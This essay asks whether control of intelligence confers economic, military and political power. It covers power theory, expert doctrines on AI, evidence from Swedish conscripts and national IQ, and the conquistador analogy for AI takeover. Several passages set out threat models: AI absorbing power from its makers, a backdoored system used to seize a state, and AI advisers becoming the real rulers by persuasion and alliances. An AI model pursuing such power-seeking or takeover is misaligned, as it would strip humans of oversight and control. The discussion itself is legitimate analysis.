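# Does control of cognitive capability bring economic, military and political power? The evidence of history and the case of AI

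## The claim and the steps it depends on

Cognitive capability is the ability of a person, group or machine to solve problems, discover, plan and persuade. Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who write about its effect on states, believe that this ability is a meta-power, meaning that its holder can use it to obtain other forms of power. On this view, a government or company that controls the production of intelligence can use it to grow rich, win wars and govern. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that much of the race to build superhuman AI rests on the idea that "intelligence = power", which he thinks is mistaken.

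Intelligence-producing capacity is whatever generates cognitive work at scale. For most of history that meant schools, research organisations and the skilled people in them. It now also includes chips, data centres and the AI models that run on them.

The strongest form of the claim starts from the premise that power of any kind depends on cognitive work, such as designing weapons, planning campaigns, finding cheaper ways to make steel, drafting tax laws and persuading parliaments to pass them. A party that can do far more of this work than its rivals should therefore gain in every field at once, a broader advantage than an oil field or an army provides. A good engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and nobody can copy one, whereas an AI model can run in as many copies as there are chips to run it. Because AI research is itself cognitive work, the holder of the best models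 can also use them to make better ones. Some writers add that humans rule over stronger animals chiefly because humans think better.

Someone who controls cognitive capability need not be clever. A king can benefit from able ministers, and a shareholder can benefit from engineers' work without being able to understand it.

### Power and its conversions

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming and distributing what nature provides. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power belongs to the state, which makes rules and settles disputes within its territory. Ideological power comes from meeting people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, as churches and nationalist movements do.

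Cognitive capability is not on this list. Science is the closest thing to it that Mann discusses, and his account of science fits the claim poorly. He separates collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. Science has enormously increased collective power, he says, but it confers little distributive power, because scientists put their work at the service of people who already hold another kind of power. His example is nuclear power, which scientists invented and which economic, political and military leaders then directed.

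That is a serious difficulty for the claim that intelligence brings power to the intelligent, but a less serious one for the claim that it brings power to whoever commands the scientists. It also raises a doubt about cause and effect. If rulers and firms acquire scientists because they are already strong, strength and science will appear together in the historical record even where science added little to that strength.

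Bertrand Russell's *Power, a new social analysis* (1938) argued that power is the fundamental concept of social science, as energy is in physics. Russell counted wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion as forms of power, and held that power continually passes from one form to another. For example, an army can seize wealth, and wealth can pay for an army or propaganda. He thought social scientists should look for the laws of these transformations.

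Russell's comparison of power with energy supports part of the claim. If power can change form, an advantage in discovery or planning could become money, arms or office. But Russell also insisted that "there is no one form from which the others are derivative". He thought military historians had once been wrong to treat armies in isolation, as were writers of his own day who derived everything from economics and others who put propaganda first. By his reasoning, a theory that put intelligence first would make the same mistake. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, G. William Domhoff also compares Mann's four sources of power to energy, since each can turn into any of the others and none is primary. This leaves a more modest claim, that cognitive capability is one convertible form of power and perhaps an unusually convertible one.

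In his 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics*, the political scientist David Baldwin doubted that power converts so freely. After the American defeat in Vietnam and the Arab oil embargo of 1973, many observers wondered how weak states kept getting their way against strong ones. A common answer was that the strong states had lacked skill or will and had played good cards badly. Baldwin suggested that they had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". A resource gives power only over certain people (its domain) and in certain matters (its scope). The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade that ability for the leadership of the Third World. Some resources even become liabilities. Baldwin remarked that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain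 to lose.

Baldwin allowed that some resources work in more situations than others. He expected information to rank high, along with money, time and a reputation for credible threats and promises, though he thought no political resource came close to money. A defender of the claim can go further and say that cognitive capability resembles skill at cards more than it resembles any one hand, since a strong player can learn bridge this week and poker the next. This is the main reason to take the claim seriously. But the player still needs cards and a seat at the table. Cognitive capability likewise depends on complements, the other things it needs in order to have an effect, such as factories, energy, soldiers, legal authority or trust.

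The word "meta-power" has another meaning in political science. Stephen Krasner, writing in 1985 about relations between rich and poor countries, used it for the power to change the rules of a game. He contrasted it with "relational" power, the power to do better under existing rules. His case was the New International Economic Order, the developing countries' campaign to rewrite the principles and procedures of world trade and finance. *Structural power* (Guzzini, 1993) discusses Krasner among the theorists who thought the study of bargaining between states missed important kinds of power. An actor can have or seek one kind of meta-power without having the other. The developing countries sought to change the rules without any lead in science or industry, and a firm with brilliant researchers may have no say over the rules.

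### Output, conversion, control and duration

The claim depends on four steps. The first, output, is that more capability yields more discoveries, goods and plans. The second, conversion, is that these yield power. The third, control, is that someone can command the capability and keep rivals from it. The fourth, duration, is that the lead lasts long enough to be useful.

Suppose two rival firms make industrial pumps. Alder has 1,000 researchers and Birch has 100, all equally good. Every new pump must run for a year on a test rig before anyone can sell it, and each firm has one rig. Alder's researchers produce more designs than the firm can test, so both firms bring out new pumps at the same rate, and the output step fails. The step can also fail in part. If discoveries grow with the square root of the number of researchers, Alder makes only about three times as many as Birch.

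Now suppose Alder has all the rigs it wants and its designs are far better. If Birch owns the only foundry that can cast them, Alder has to make a deal with Birch, which can demand most of the profit. Alder fails at conversion because it lacks a complement. Suppose instead that Alder has its own foundry, but its researchers are free to do paid work for Birch in the evenings. Then the capacity exists, but Alder's directors do not control it. Finally, suppose the researchers are loyal and the foundry is busy, but Alder needs two years to expand production while Birch needs only six months to take a pump apart and copy it. Then Alder's lead is real, but it ends before Alder can earn much from it.

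If all four steps hold, Alder takes the market for pumps, which is a limited form of economic power. To gain political power, it must go through conversion again with other complements, and a competition authority may break it up before it succeeds.

The whole claim is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have held, should give the whole claim about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. For example, Alder might earn enough from its early designs to build a foundry. A lead also only has to last longer than conversion takes, so a shorter lead is enough if conversion is faster.

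Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users, affects national power in two ways. A new technology adds little to a country's power until the country's own firms, hospitals and army units adopt it, so slow diffusion at home delays the conversion of capability into power. Fast diffusion abroad shortens the country's lead. A lead is hardest to keep in a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, is useful in most sectors and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Its owner earns most by selling it widely, but wide sales help rivals learn from it.

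Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an example that combines several of these problems. American companies have superhuman AI, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries, so the American systems teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots. An American company with no competitor could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several compete, the German owners may keep most of them. In either case, the robots are in Germany, where others can study them.

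### Who relies on the claim, and who doubts it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. The extinction doctrine predicts that humans will lose control of such a system, and probably die out or permanently lose their say over the future. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over much human work without overturning the present order of states and markets. The camps differ over the four steps roughly as follows.

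| Doctrine | Output | Conversion | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates | New weapons and industries overwhelm rivals | The developers stay in command | The lead widens by itself |
| Extinction | Much the same as under dominance | AI could defeat any human opposition | Humans lose command | The AI's position becomes permanent |
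| Replacement | Progress is usually slower | Productivity rises within the existing order | Owners and governments stay in command | No state gains power over all the others |

The dominance camp's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have since described a milder "decisive economic advantage".

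Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the sharpest version of the argument about timing in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, better systems make faster progress, so the leader's advantage grows. If that process is rapid, Aschenbrenner wrote, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The military consequences Aschenbrenner lists include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Most of these require factories, and Aschenbrenner expected older militaries to be outclassed "within a matter of years", so a lead of months is enough only if it keeps growing while the factories are built.

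Companies have made similar arguments about themselves. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more cautiously that democracies "may be able to" turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, considers such a lasting lead plausible. But he calls the story of a race between the United States and China largely a fiction, and says that many of the people who tell it stand to profit from it.

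Even if a country won, it is unclear who in that country would hold the power. If the United States controlled AI, for example, that control could rest with the president, a company board or a few employees. Amadori and colleagues point out that an engineer or a foreign hacker might build a backdoor into the winning system and use it to seize the state.

Aguirre's view is closest to that of the extinction camp. He grants that the potential gains look enormous, since companies hope to capture part of a world economy of about $100 trillion by replacing paid labour, and military leaders hope for the greatest change in warfare since nuclear weapons. But he argues that autonomous AI with abilities beyond those of the best humans would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. He does not dispute the link between intelligence and power, only that humans would be the ones to benefit.

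The replacement camp is the loosest of the three. It includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and, in some of their essays, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, although other writings by Amodei are cited for the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge across the categories, and they are themselves advocates of urgent international coordination to limit the risks of AI. Their third category also combines two kinds of doubt about whether control of AI brings power. LeCun doubts the output, because he expects slower progress. Others accept fast progress but expect rivals to copy it.

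Forethought shares much of the second doubt. Its essay considers four objections to the idea that one country could outgrow all others, and finds diffusion the most convincing. It tentatively concludes that the leader in AI probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would lose it some income. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

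The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the doubt in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter. Replying to another participant's example of a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive, Christiano said the team would still have a modest share of world output. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, about a tenth of the total that Aguirre gives. He added that a firm that did come to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's. He saw little reason to think AI exceptional unless the change was sudden. If AI research went quickly and unexpectedly from a small part of the economy to the most valuable thing in it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

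## Cognitive ability and power among species, individuals and nations

If cognitive capability brings power, cleverer species should rule the others, cleverer people should hold more power, and nations with abler people should be richer and stronger. Among species, the evidence rests on a single case, humans. Among individuals, the link is weak. Among nations, the link looks much stronger, though researchers disagree about how much of it is causal.

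### Humans and other animals

Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), this is why the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In a talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom argues that the cognitive difference was small. He says the brains of the bonobo Kanzi and the physicist Edward Witten look basically the same, and that their last common ancestor lived only 250,000 generations ago, which he thinks is too recent for complicated new machinery to have evolved since. He concludes that "relatively minor changes" led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that another change of that kind could have enormous consequences.

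The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more guarded version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Humans have used these abilities, along with the culture and technology they inherit, to build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. Carlsmith sees no reason why human brains should be the upper limit of intelligence. Neurons, for example, fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times.

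Still, Carlsmith calls the argument from species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) raised a similar objection, that brains became much larger and more complex before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. He also gave little weight to speed, since a slow machine can do whatever a machine ten times faster can do if its owner waits ten times as long.

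*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online reply, objects that Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. This is a fair objection to the elephant example, but not to Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees, which are cleverer than mice. The reply also answers the point about speed by imagining a company that finds a potion to make its employees work ten times faster. The writer thinks this company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it.

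*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines AI scientists no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. They would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. No two animals differ by nearly that much, so Bensinger sees little reason to expect AI to relate to humans as elephants do to mice. But he concedes that some discoveries might require a huge particle accelerator, and that the resources to build it could then matter more than speed of thought, much as having only one test rig held back the pump company Alder.

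It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from individual intelligence. Carlsmith notes that a lone human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that humans might owe their power to better ways of storing and passing on information rather than to general intelligence. Another thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. On this view, human intelligence has changed too little since then to explain the difference, which came from writing, farming and other parts of culture. A third participant replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

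In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together. Language makes knowledge more valuable, because someone who knows how to make a good trap can trade that knowledge as well as use it. If Pinker is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of their power humans owe to intelligence alone.

The importance of culture makes it less likely that one brilliant machine, starting from nothing, would quickly overpower everyone. As the participant who raised the question of culture acknowledged, it is less reassuring about machines that can learn from what humans have written and pass on what they learn. The comparison with other species also cannot show whether the owner of an intelligent system would gain power from it, because nobody owned the first humans or profited from their intelligence.

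### Stalin, Trevithick and the Swedish conscripts

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He came to see that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. It links intelligence to power by definition. Patel then tried a narrower definition, skill with abstract concepts, and found that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill. "The physicists are not running the world," he wrote. He suspected that extreme power might correlate less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

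Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about the link between cognitive ability and power, because they reward strategic reasoning and little else. In real life, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

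Patel's other example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine. According to Patel, he died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had a great many people like Trevithick, and Patel believes they helped it build a global empire.

A reader replied to Patel that intelligence can still matter even if other traits do too. The reader asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Cases such as Stalin and Trevithick cannot settle these questions, because anyone can pick an example of a clever person who failed or a dull person who succeeded.

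The evidence from Sweden is much better. For decades its army tested nearly every young man, usually at 18, before he had much of a career. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and scored them on traits such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these records with company registers for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, was taller than 74 per cent of men, and scored above 83 per cent in cognitive ability and above 92 per cent in the psychologist's assessment of personality.

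Fewer than a fifth of these executives came from the top 5 per cent in cognitive ability. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. Knüpfer and his co-authors suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the cleverest people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of the job. That cannot be the whole explanation, because for every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men with better traits than the median one held lower managerial posts. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as people outside the elite professions, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for all three traits.

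*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked scores from the same army tests to more than 200,000 candidates who stood for local or national office between 1982 and 2010. The scores exist only for men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. On a bell curve, that puts the average mayor above about 75 per cent of men and the average member of parliament above about 80 per cent. Politicians also outscored their own brothers by a wide margin, so family background does not explain the result.

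But other professions scored higher. The following averages from 2011 are on the army's scale of 1 to 9, where the average man scores about 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
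| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

People who study politics are cleverer, on average, than politicians. Among politicians, cognitive ability does not quite match power either. Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, but mayors score slightly lower on cognitive ability.

Patel is therefore right that the cleverest people are not in charge, and his reader is right that intelligence helps. Intelligence seems to help people qualify for powerful positions, but it doesn't seem to determine which of the many qualified candidates get them. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one country, and Sweden is a stable democracy whose parties choose candidates with some care. Its mayors and executives also have far less power than Stalin had, so the data are not a test of what Patel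 says about the extremes.

### Why ability might matter more for nations

In a 2000 study, the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko compared countries' results in international mathematics and science tests with their economic growth. As Garett Jones recounts in *Hive Mind*, they found that test scores predicted growth better than years of schooling did. They also found that within a country, people with higher scores earned only slightly more than average, but countries with higher average scores grew exceptionally fast.

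IQ is more strongly associated with income between countries than within them, which Jones, an economist at George Mason University, calls the paradox of IQ. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) reports his figures that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent more income within a country, while one extra point in a country's average goes with 6 per cent more. These percentages compound over larger gaps. *National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) associates a 15-point gap with wages about 15 per cent higher for a person and productivity about 150 per cent higher for a country.

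Jones attributes this to spillovers, the benefits that one person's ability brings to others. Suppose each point of a worker's own IQ adds 1 per cent to that worker's income, and each point of the national average adds 5 per cent to everybody's. Two workers in the same country share the same national average, so a one-point gap between them changes their relative income by only 1 per cent. Between countries, both effects apply, and a one-point gap in average IQ produces a 6 per cent gap in income. The clever worker, like Trevithick, receives only a small part of the benefits he produces.

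Jones proposes several ways this could happen. More intelligent people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. They cooperate more in experiments where cheating would benefit them in the short run, and this kind of trust helps sustain good institutions. They are more likely to vote for policies that favour markets and trade, which Jones regards as a cause of prosperity.

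The remaining channel is teamwork on products that a single mistake can ruin, such as computer chips. A small improvement in skill matters much more here when the whole team has it than when one worker does. If a product needs 20 workers, each responsible for one step, and each gets it right 95 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of the products work. Replacing one of them with a worker who succeeds 99 per cent of the time raises the team's output by about 4 per cent. Replacing all 20 with such workers raises the share of products that work to about 82 per cent, more than double the original figure.

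Migration fits this account. According to Jones, average wages among immigrants to the United States from different Asian and Pacific countries differ by only 20 to 30 per cent, far less than productivity differs among those countries. Where people work must therefore matter a great deal, but the reason need not be the intelligence of their neighbours. Honest courts, good roads or a long peace would also raise everyone's income, and if countries with these advantages also had higher test scores, the 1 per cent and 6 per cent figures would look the same. Hanushek and Kimko themselves thought that comparisons between countries "appear to overstate the causal impact" of test scores. Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider tried to rule out such explanations with hundreds of statistical tests that allowed for region, religion, openness to trade and other factors. Average IQ still predicted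 prosperity, which makes coincidence less likely, but the tests could not account for influences that nobody measured.

The IQ data are also weak. Much of Jones's work relies on national averages compiled by Richard Lynn, a psychologist who also promoted contested theories about race and intelligence. Jones says that some of Lynn's averages rest on careful samples of a thousand or more students and others on whichever classrooms were available. It is also hard to use a test in a country it was not designed for. Researchers who studied the effects of arsenic on children in Bangladesh replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute", but were still reluctant to express the results as IQ points because nobody had standardised a test for the country.

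IQ scores in rich countries rose by two or three points a decade during the twentieth century. James Flynn, who discovered the trend, doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. He thought modern life had come to resemble an IQ test, with more sorting, classifying and systematic thinking. If so, a country's average score partly measures how modern the country is, and would be expected to rise with income.

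Wealth may also raise ability. In an experiment in the Indian city of Pune, ten weeks of zinc supplements raised the number of correct answers on a pattern-finding test by 15 to 25 per cent. Studies in China, India and the Philippines link arsenic, fluoride and lead to lower scores. Jones cites this research as a reason to hope that poor countries can raise their scores, but it means that poverty can cause low scores as well as result from them.

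There is some evidence that high scores came before wealth. A blog review, Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016), points out that Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they were rich. Jones notes that wealthy countries with lower scores often have abundant natural resources, which suggests that growing rich, from oil for example, is not enough to produce high scores. Causation probably runs both ways, so the 6 per cent figure is likely to overstate how much ability benefits a nation.

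A nation can be rich without being powerful. Singapore and Finland, which Jones names among the countries with the best test results, are prosperous and well governed, but neither can dictate to larger neighbours. A high average score helps a country's people produce more together, which is the collective power that Mann attributed to science. Power over other countries also depends on the size of the population and on what the government can do with the wealth they produce.

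### Copies of an AI model as a nation

As Patel concludes, a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI model has something more like a small nation of skilled workers than a single genius. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking humanity. One of his readers agreed but did not find this reassuring, arguing that an AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and transfer its memories.

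In Jones's account, when a country's people become more capable, most of the benefit goes to their compatriots, and no one can collect it all. But a company that owns every member of an AI team can keep the gains from their cooperation, except what competition forces it to pass on to customers. The owner of a thousand AI inventors might earn a lot from them, even though a human inventor like Trevithick may get little from his own ability.

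Applying Jones's numbers to AI would be a mistake, because they come from human societies and some of his channels, such as saving and voting, have no obvious counterpart among copies of a model. The example of the 20 workers also assumes that their mistakes are independent, but copies of one model may share a blind spot, which would make them poor at catching each other's errors.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Patel's essay challenged the idea that physicists' lack of power tells us much about AI. A brilliant physicist may be bad with people, and a skilled politician may not know what physics makes possible, so humans have to cooperate to combine these talents. An AI with the right training could in principle have both, and thousands of instances could pursue the same goals together. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has,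 but says that training models to be good at economically valuable tasks such as coding does not bring them much closer to power.

Social skill would remove one of the obstacles that Patel describes, the difficulty of winning people's trust, but it would not give an AI legal authority. An AI cannot take office under present laws, so to gain political power, a persuasive AI would have to work through a human officeholder or persuade officials to obey it even though it holds no office.

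## Conquest by small European forces in the sixteenth century

For about half a year from November 1519, Hernán Cortés governed the Aztec capital through the emperor, Moctezuma, whom he had taken hostage. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that an advanced AI could take power in much the same way. He grouped Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured a string of Indian Ocean ports for Portugal. Each usually had no more than about a thousand European soldiers and fought states with far more people and money.

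Kokotajlo uses these cases to answer the kind of arithmetic that Paul Christiano used, in which a small group owns too little of the world to take it over unless it grows extraordinarily fast. Kokotajlo thinks a conqueror can start small. He attributes the Iberian successes to somewhat better technology and somewhat better "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He suggests that the cunning came from experience, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. To show that equipment alone was not enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. Kokotajlo is not a historian and calls the part about cunning a guess.

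If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could take over without miraculous weapons. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough, and superior intelligence might give it the advantage that experience gave the Spaniards. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

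### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with 450 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The expedition was illegal because Cortés had sailed from Cuba before the island's governor could remove him from command.

Cortés had to learn about the country as he went, and some of what he learned was wrong. In September he reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four city-states that had long resisted the Aztecs, and sent horsemen to capture a small party of warriors. The warriors fought back, killing two horses and wounding two men. According to HistoryNet, this surprised Cortés because he had "profoundly misinterpreted" his earlier fights. He had beaten a Maya army without realising that most of its soldiers were conscripted commoners.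 He also thought the Aztecs were weak because they hadn't fought him, when in fact their emperor had ordered them not to, and he overrated the Totonacs, his first important allies.

The Tlaxcalans then became Cortés's most valuable partners, after their leaders had argued over the alliance. According to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, the elder Xicoténcatl, ruler of one of the four cities, sided with another ruler who favoured it, while Xicoténcatl's son, who led the warriors, opposed it. Cortés could negotiate only because Maya rulers had given him Malintzin, an enslaved young woman who spoke Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and was a gifted diplomat.

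With Tlaxcalan help, Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, where Moctezuma received him and soon became his prisoner. In April 1520 Moctezuma learned that more Spanish ships had reached the coast. According to another HistoryNet article, the governor of Cuba had sent 18 ships and some 900 soldiers to punish Cortés for disobeying his orders. Cortés left a garrison in the capital and surprised the newcomers near the coast. He took the survivors into his own army, and by these figures most of his Spanish soldiers were then men who had come to Mexico to arrest him.

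Meanwhile the capital had turned against the garrison. Cortés fought his way back in, was besieged in the palace, and broke out on the night of 30 June, losing several hundred Spaniards and thousands of Tlaxcalans. By then Moctezuma was dead. The Spaniards had to flee because controlling the emperor had not been enough to control the empire. They took refuge in Tlaxcala. If the Tlaxcalans had turned them away, the conquest would probably have ended there.

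Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. The next ruler was inexperienced and had only months to prepare for Cortés's return. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), puts the final attacking force at 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native Americans, so Europeans made up little more than 1 per cent of it. The city fell in August 1521 after a siege of nearly three months.

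### What the Spaniards knew and what they were given

The boats are the clearest case of good planning. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and narrow causeways with removable bridges joined it to the shore. Cortés saw on his first visit that the Aztecs could trap and starve him there, so he had four brigantines built. These small armed galleys could each carry a cannon and 75 men, but the Aztecs destroyed them during the uprising. He had thirteen more built some fifty miles away, out of the enemy's reach, and taken to the lake in pieces. In the siege, the new boats drove off Aztec canoes, stopped food from reaching the city and shelled buildings from its canals. But the allies carried the pieces overland and cut gaps in the causeways to let the boats through.

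Some evidence also supports Kokotajlo's idea that experience mattered. The University of Texas exhibit denies that the conquistadors were exceptional, on the grounds that they were using practices developed since the early 1400s. But if these practices were routine for the Spaniards and new to the Aztecs, they gave the Spaniards the kind of advantage Kokotajlo has in mind. The two sides also had different aims. According to Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, the Aztecs usually fought to impose tribute and take captives, and expected a losing enemy to give in, whereas the Spaniards meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight.

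It is harder to credit the Spaniards with superior knowledge of Mexican politics. Cortés must have learned much of what he knew about local enmities from Malintzin and his allies, who had their own reasons for telling him. The exhibit describes the Tlaxcalans as well aware of what the newcomers wanted and says they used them to further local interests. An Oxford University Press (2021) article on the conquest traces the myth of a few heroic Spaniards to European and Euro-American writers. It also rejects the related myth that the Tlaxcalans were traitors, since there was not yet a Mexican nation to betray. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk made a similar point, drawing on Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples looking for allies against the strongest power among them.

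Hoffman replies that the allies' decision to join Cortés is evidence for the power of Spanish technology. The Tlaxcalans could not take Tenochtitlan by themselves, but Spanish horsemen, swords and cannon could open a gap in the Aztec lines for tens of thousands of allied warriors to pour through. He calls the technology and the numbers complementary, which seems right, because the city would probably have held if either had been missing. It therefore makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the victory.

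Disease is the hardest factor for Kokotajlo's argument to accommodate. After readers including Matthew Barnett pressed him on it, he added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had since read three long histories. The order of events partly supports him, since Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and captured the emperor before the epidemic began. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to fight a bitter siege. But the epidemic struck after Cortés's worst defeat, when he most needed the enemy to be weak. It also helped him politically, because he could replace allied leaders who died with successors loyal to himself.

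After the conquest, the Spaniards kept most of the system through which Aztec officials had collected tribute from the countryside for the capital, and put Spaniards or allies into the key posts (University of Texas at Austin, 2024). Hoffman cites estimates that Spanish America in the 1570s had only about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry and perhaps 8 to 10 million Native Americans.

### Peru and the Indian Ocean

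Pizarro's first success depended even less on numbers. In 1532 he had 167 men and no local allies when he ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, whose bodyguard numbered 5,000 to 6,000. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantages were horsemen with swords and lances and the discipline of his troops, more than half of whom had probably fought Native Americans before. Pizarro then extorted 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold for Atahualpa's release, but still killed him.

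Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa is the best evidence that a few people with surprise on their side can seize a state before they have any local support. Holding the state was harder and depended on local allies. The Inca Empire had just been through a civil war, and after Atahualpa's death Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. When Manco rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards and their native allies held Cuzco for a year against an army of more than 100,000. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

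Albuquerque's campaigns are a better test of Kokotajlo's claim that conquest does not require an epidemic, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had the same immunities as Europeans. Some of Albuquerque's opponents also had more cannon than he did. He still captured Malacca, a port that controlled one of the main routes to China, from defenders who outnumbered the Portuguese nearly twenty to one. His men turned back war elephants with their pikes. The Portuguese immediately built a fortress there, which in 1568 withstood a besieging force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies.

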